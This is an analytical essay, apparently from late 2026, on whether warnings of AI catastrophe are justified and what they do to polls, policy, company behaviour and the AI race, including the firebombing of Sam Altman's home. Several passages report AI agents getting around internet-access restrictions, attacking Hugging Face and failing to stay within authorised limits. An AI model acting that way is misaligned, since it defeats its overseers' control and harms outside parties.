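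Russian Field asked whether the fears were justified or exaggerated, which is the question critics of catastrophe talk care about most. Komsomolskaya Pravda states that more than 60% called them justified, but its own figures of 18% "definitely" and 41% "rather" justified add up to 59%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because two numbers that round to 18 and 41 always total less than 60. The average of the four age groups, 58.5%, also fits the lower figure. The error is small, but it moves the headline figure past a round number. The poll also asked about losing control, which is a much milder event than extinction.

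Adding a condition to a survey question can also raise agreement. Future of Life Institute (2025), the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who is confident that companies will install safeguards could still agree with that statement. Offering a milder alternative lowers agreement. Opinion split when Gallup offered a more reassuring description of AI alongside the statement that it "threatens to harm humans and society".

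Mentioning AI may itself prompt some worry. In 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. In another YouGov survey, which asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the second figure should logically be at least as high as the first. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but a rebellious machine is also easier to picture than an unnamed invention. In YouGov's 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did.

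It's easy to agree with a pollster, and many respondents have never considered the question before, so The Argument's poll also tested voters' priorities. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. They may expect rent and medical bills to arrive sooner, so the headline's conclusion that they "don't care" is harsh. Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly.

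SmarterArticles makes the same point about behaviour. About 300 people joined a march through London in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever held about AI safety. The post also notes that Gallup's March survey of Americans' worries covered 16 subjects, but not AI. That is poor evidence, because respondents can't choose a subject that isn't on the list. People can also be frightened without marching. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a report on an AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His main concern was self-driving trucks.

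### Did the coverage cause the fear?

The YouGov and Politico polls are weak evidence that frightening news made people more afraid of AI, because their headline figures count different answers. SmarterArticles credits the news with the rise from 53% in YouGov's October 2025 poll to 63% in Politico's September 2026 poll, which was taken just after a wave of such coverage. But YouGov's figure counts people who thought destruction likely, while Politico's includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. Counting only the two stronger answers in the Politico poll gives 37%, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the coverage had calmed people down.

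Polls that repeat a question are more useful, and they recorded little change. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). After the September coverage, the figure was 53%. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The Straits Times reported that this was the highest figure since the question began in March, but the September sample was 1,277 people and August's was similar, so chance could produce a three-point difference. Yet 69% of respondents had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Neither question was about extinction, so fear of extinction may have grown more than these figures suggest.

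Attitudes did change sharply earlier. Pew Research Center (2025) asks people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and was 50% in June 2025. The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction both came out between the first two of those dates. But in the same months, millions of people used ChatGPT for the first time, and teachers and illustrators had new reasons to worry about their work. Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

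Concern about AI also falls at times. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Even if concern and coverage had always risen together, concern could be driving coverage, since anxious people click on alarming stories and editors notice. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to interview the same people before and after a wave of coverage and record what each had read.

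Such a study would also have to explain why the same events affect people differently. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Both groups lived through the same warnings, but they tend to follow different outlets and trust different politicians, and in September President Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax.

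## What does catastrophic talk do to policy, companies and other work on AI harms?

Most voters who think AI could end humanity don't rank it among their top issues, so their fear may change little by itself. A small group of legislators, foundation officers and company heads decides which AI harms to regulate and which to fund work on. Critics say that talk of catastrophe makes these people neglect present harms, helps the largest companies, speeds up the AI race it was meant to slow and may drive someone to violence. These are causal claims, so the critics need evidence that things would have gone better without the talk.

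### Attention in legislatures and foundations

Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that frightening headlines make ordinary people care less about present harms. Institutions might behave differently, because a committee has limited hearing days and a foundation has limited money. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this argument in Undark in 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction was published. He wrote that people could attend to both kinds of harm in theory, but that money and attention are finite in practice, and that the statement's use of the word "priority" seemed to be an acknowledgment of this.

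Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the popular version of the argument into explicit premises. They begin with four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate the public debate on policy and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
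4. Political leaders concentrate on laws for AI systems that don't exist yet.

A further premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry about AI, which is simpler than supposing that the worry attracted the investment. Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. AI companies also respond to current embarrassments. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief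 executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they grant that there may be some distraction. For example, people worried about biased software may want developers to clean up their training data, which people worried about superintelligence may consider useless. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, but his job matters less because readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves. A bigger problem is that the paper concentrates on the four indirect effects, and Calo's argument about finite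 attention doesn't depend on them. If a senator has one afternoon for AI and spends it on superintelligence, biased hiring software gets no attention, even if no company planned it.

Some of the paper's evidence comes from a late 2023 analysis by a writer who works in AI governance and leans towards the camp that worries about extinction. The writer looked for signs that campaigners against present harms had lost ground after that spring's warnings, using a statistical model to estimate how Google searches about existential risk affected searches on other subjects, allowing for general interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches about copyright fell by about the same amount. Most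 of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

The League's funding grew too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is evidence for the opposite view, since three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already dealing with present harms. The writer admits each piece of evidence is weak, and a few months was too short for many foundations to change their plans.

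Extinction warnings can also divert money from work on present AI harms even when funding for that work grows. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on present harms from AI. After ChatGPT appears, it raises its AI budget to $30 million, with $12 million for present harms and $18 million for research on extinction. Work on present harms now gets $2 million more. But if the foundation would have raised the budget to $15 million without the extinction warnings and spent it all on present harms, the warnings cost that work $3 million. If it would have left the budget at $10 million, the warnings brought that work an extra $2 million. The foundation's accounts would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the warnings reduced or increased funding for present harms.

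To settle the question, researchers would have to estimate what institutions would have done without the warnings. Coxon's resignation offers an opportunity, because he presumably didn't time it to suit legislative calendars. Researchers could list the hearings on surveillance or hiring software that committees had planned by August 2026, then check which took place and what replaced the rest. Foundations could disclose which applications they rejected in order to pay for research on extinction. Records of how regulators' staff spend their hours would be more informative than a count of new laws, since a government can ban deepfakes without assigning anyone to enforce the ban.

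The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to count work that addresses both catastrophic risks and other AI harms. For instance, if companies had to report serious failures, officials would learn about discriminatory software as well as AI agents that had escaped human control.

### Whom do the warnings help?

Critics on the right and the left both say the warnings serve the companies that issue them, but they describe nearly opposite schemes. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory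 frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Amodei wrote that the company believed in speaking honestly about both risks and benefits (2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

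A rule can favour large firms without mentioning them. If every developer has to spend $10 million a year on audits and lawyers, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $20 million spends half. But this advantage disappears if the rule exempts small developers. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, was aimed at the largest models, and he complained that it overlooked the risks from smaller ones. Anyone who alleges regulatory capture therefore has to name a particular rule and show who would pay for it.

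In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying Washington to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after it didn't sign a letter supporting them. Twenty-five other companies had signed. Restrictions would have hampered Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Such lobbying would be a clear way for the company to profit from fear, but not signing the letter is poor evidence that it lobbied.

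Calo makes a version of the charge that is more common on the left. He believes most of the people who signed the extinction statement were sincere, but asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He suggests one reason is that warning about a hypothetical danger costs a company far less than fixing biased software or using less energy. He also thinks the warning is good advertising, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and businesses will worry about being left behind without it.

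An opinion piece in Salon in September 2026 calls talk of AI escaping its makers "an accountability sink coupled with an investor pitch", meaning that such talk shifts blame for people's decisions onto the machine and also impresses potential investors. The piece quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who said the "machine-god narrative" is meant to distract people from autonomous weapons, climate damage and bosses who use AI as an excuse to lay off workers.

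Sacks thinks Anthropic spreads fear to get rules, while Calo thinks companies can use fear of a remote danger to avoid rules that would cost them money. OpenAI's behaviour fits Calo's account better. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and New Humanist reports that a year later OpenAI was among the companies whose lobbying helped defeat SB 1047. Anthropic has been more supportive of regulation than most of its competitors, so Sacks could be right about it, but a company that really feared its technology would also ask for rules.

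Warning the public is a flawed way to escape blame, because a company that has called its technology dangerous can hardly plead later that it didn't know. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the suit appears to single the company out. No court has tested the allegations yet, but at least one state government has not accepted rogue agents as an excuse.

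### What the companies gave up

A company's decisions are better evidence of what it believes than its warnings, provided that it has to give something up to carry them out. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

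An agreement among AI companies to slow down would be ambiguous evidence that they believe their own warnings. Companies that feared what they were building would have reason to make one, but firms often profit from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown could protect the leaders from challengers. Letting in outside evaluators is more convincing evidence, because they may find things the company would rather hide. How convincing it is depends on whether the evaluators can publish what they find.

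Some decisions more obviously delayed the companies' work. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

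These decisions delayed products while competitors kept selling theirs, so they are hard to explain as advertising. But they don't show that OpenAI expects extinction. Its agents had just attacked another company, which gave it a reason to pause whatever it believed about extinction, just as a carmaker has a reason to recall cars with faulty brakes. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI took the loss of control over its current systems seriously, or at least feared lawsuits.

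A company's support for a particular bill, such as California's SB 813 on independent checks of AI models, is harder to interpret. The company may support the bill because it fears the technology, because it can afford the checks more easily than a start-up can, or because it expects stricter rules if the bill fails.

A selfish motive doesn't make a warning false, but it does affect how much a listener should change her mind. She can work that out from this formula:

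odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a scientist with nothing to gain would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. His warning triples the odds, so a listener who put the danger at 1% should now put it at about 3%. A company that profits from fear might issue the warning 90% of the time in either case. That warning leaves the odds unchanged, so the listener should stay at 1%. She would have reason to go lower only if the company were more likely to warn when there was no danger. Likewise, an AI investor who would call the fears exaggerated whatever the evidence gives listeners no reason to lower their estimates.

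### Can warnings speed up the race?

Gary Marcus accepts that most people who warn of imminent disaster mean well, but he thinks they have achieved the opposite of what they wanted. In his March 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says they spent years telling the public and officials that language models were about to change the world. In his view, this gave AI companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and helped persuade the White House that the models were critical to the nation's survival.

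Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the head of the US military. Amodei refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop. Hegseth then made a deal with Altman, which Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the hype. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that people warning about uncontrollable machines failed to consider what the humans in government would do once they believed the technology was that important.

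Each step in this story has other possible causes. The companies promoted their own products, and millions of people found out what ChatGPT could do by using it. Marcus assumes that the models were much less useful than people warning of catastrophe claimed. The more the models have improved since, the less hype is needed to explain why an army wants them. He qualifies his point about Hegseth with "perhaps" and offers no evidence of what officials had read or whom they believed. His argument ends with unreliable AI accelerating wars by accident and perhaps causing millions of unnecessary deaths, which is about as speculative as many of the forecasts he criticises.

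The history of the companies supports the backfire argument better. Someone who believes that superintelligence is near and dangerous may conclude that nobody should build it, or that they should build it first. Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. Elon Musk, another founder, warned in 2016 that Google DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and he now says the world can trust his own company, xAI, to build superintelligence. According to New Humanist, AI leaders tend to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and that a rival's will destroy it. Coxon and Marks described similar reasoning among their colleagues.

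The warnings therefore probably brought some talented people and rich investors into the race. It is less clear whether they made it faster overall, because Google and others were already working on AI and might have reached the same point without the extra competition. The effect may also depend on the kind of warning. People have a strong reason to hurry if they hear that the first company to build a superintelligence will control the future, but there is no advantage in being first if nobody can control it.

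Marcus also fears that when artificial general intelligence arrives, people will ignore the warnings because they have heard too many. In terms of the formula, each false alarm suggests to listeners that the speaker would warn them even if there were no danger. If they come to think the scientist in the example issues a warning 90% of the time even when there is no danger, his next one won't change their minds at all. Careful speakers may lose credibility too, since few people track each speaker's record separately.

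So far there is little sign of this. Most Americans followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, and many told pollsters they were worried. The bigger test will come when the dates in some recent warnings pass. If AI is still under control at the end of 2027, critics will count Coxon's remark to the Wall Street Journal as a failed prediction, even though he only said things "could be" out of control by then. Speakers can limit the damage by saying which event they mean and how likely they think it is, so that people can later tell a missed forecast from a risk that didn't materialise.

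### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In late 2025, New Humanist warned that fear of AI could itself become dangerous. It said governments might rush through laws that outlast the panic, and cited a proposal for an international system to monitor the computing power that developers use for advanced models. The report containing the proposal acknowledged that such a system could "infringe on civil liberties" and entrench authoritarian governments. The magazine argued that any restrictions should go through public debate and the courts. It also said that frustrated people might turn to violence if the law failed them, though it described AI safety activism up to then as "almost monastic".

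At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire but injured nobody, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters shortly afterwards.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that a Texas man travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors say he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's building with a chair and said he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. They also say he carried a document advocating the murder of AI executives and investors, with a list of names and addresses. According to the complaint, the document discussed "our impending extinction".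 The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm. California also charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI and had acted because of a mental health crisis, "not any desire to harm", according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). She accused prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case into attempted murder, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. A prosecutor complained in court that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over, Courthouse News reported.

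In July, Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had then ruled on what he did, what he intended or whether he was ill, and the law presumes him innocent.

Two days after the fire, somebody fired a shot from a moving car near the house. Police arrested two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*. That offence doesn't imply that they were aiming at Altman or cared about AI, though some people took the shooting for a copycat attack.

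Moreno-Gama had belonged to the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for pausing the training of the most powerful AI models. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member who hosts a debate show, says Moreno-Gama posted about 30 messages there. Shapira remembers him hinting at taking matters into his own hands, and other members telling him that they didn't do that. PauseAI banned him after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also condemned the violence, as Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged* reports. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

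Others blamed the best-known people warning of catastrophe, above all Yudkowsky. In a 2023 article for Time, he had proposed an international ban on training the most powerful models and said governments should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres. Steven Balik, a short seller and data engineer, told Shapira that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira replied that any treaty needs enforcement, which may include force. He is right that this differs from encouraging private violence, just as allowing the police to use force differs from encouraging civilians to use it.

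Balik's worry doesn't depend entirely on that article. A reader who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide on his own that attacking them is self-defence. People who issue the warnings have good answers to this. Killing an executive would be murder based on a forecast. It wouldn't stop his company, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit everyone working for a treaty. Speakers who think extinction is likely should give these answers themselves, because some of their listeners take the forecast literally.

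This case can't show how much the warnings contributed. If prosecutors are right about the document, fear of extinction was probably at least part of the motive. But if he was psychotic, as the defence says, he might have fixed on a different fear had he never heard of AI risk. Millions of people heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. Researchers would have to compare threats and attacks over time and across movements to find out whether such talk makes violence more common. Those movements should include the environmental and anti-nuclear campaigns, some of whose members have damaged property.

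Even if talk of AI catastrophe were proven to have contributed to an attack, that wouldn't settle who is to blame. A doctor who reports that a factory is poisoning a river isn't responsible if a stranger attacks the factory's owner, but she would be if she had published the owner's address and urged people to stop him by any means.

### When officials dismiss the warnings

An official who has heard about all these harms might decide that ignoring the warnings is safest. In September 2026, according to Salon, President Trump publicly called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and claimed that a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" was all the country needed to regulate the technology. He also told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and said that any attempt to rein in AI would help China.

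Calling the danger a hoax implies that people are lying about it, and the evidence is against that. Hubinger and his colleagues may be wrong about the danger, but companies only pretending to worry would have little reason to withhold a product they could sell. A strong president isn't much of a safeguard either, because he can't respond to an incident he doesn't know about, and OpenAI itself didn't know its agents had broken in until Hugging Face told it.

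Trump's point about China is more serious, since an American slowdown could give the lead to a government that takes fewer precautions. But it holds only if whoever builds the most powerful AI can control it, which the people warning of catastrophe doubt. If they are right, the country that builds it first will suffer along with everyone else, so both countries have a reason to negotiate.

Dismissing the danger of extinction doesn't free officials to deal with present harms, as critics who call talk of extinction a distraction might hope. The argument that any attempt to rein in AI helps China also counts against rules on surveillance and hiring software. Trump's position did allow some action, though, since the leading companies made their voluntary agreement at the White House at the end of that month.

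The harm done by wrongly dismissing the warnings depends on what officials could have done with the time. When the possible loss is very large, even a modest reduction in its probability matters a lot, but some of the most useful preparations are slow. A government needs years to train inspectors who understand the models, and at least months to set up incident reporting or agree with other countries on how to shut down an AI that is out of control. If the warnings are wrong, it has spent some money on salaries and paperwork, and it can use the same inspectors against fraud and faulty software. If they are right and it has prepared nothing, it will have to choose in an emergency between doing very little and seizing the sweeping powers that New Humanist warns about. Officials who worry about panic therefore also have a reason to start early.
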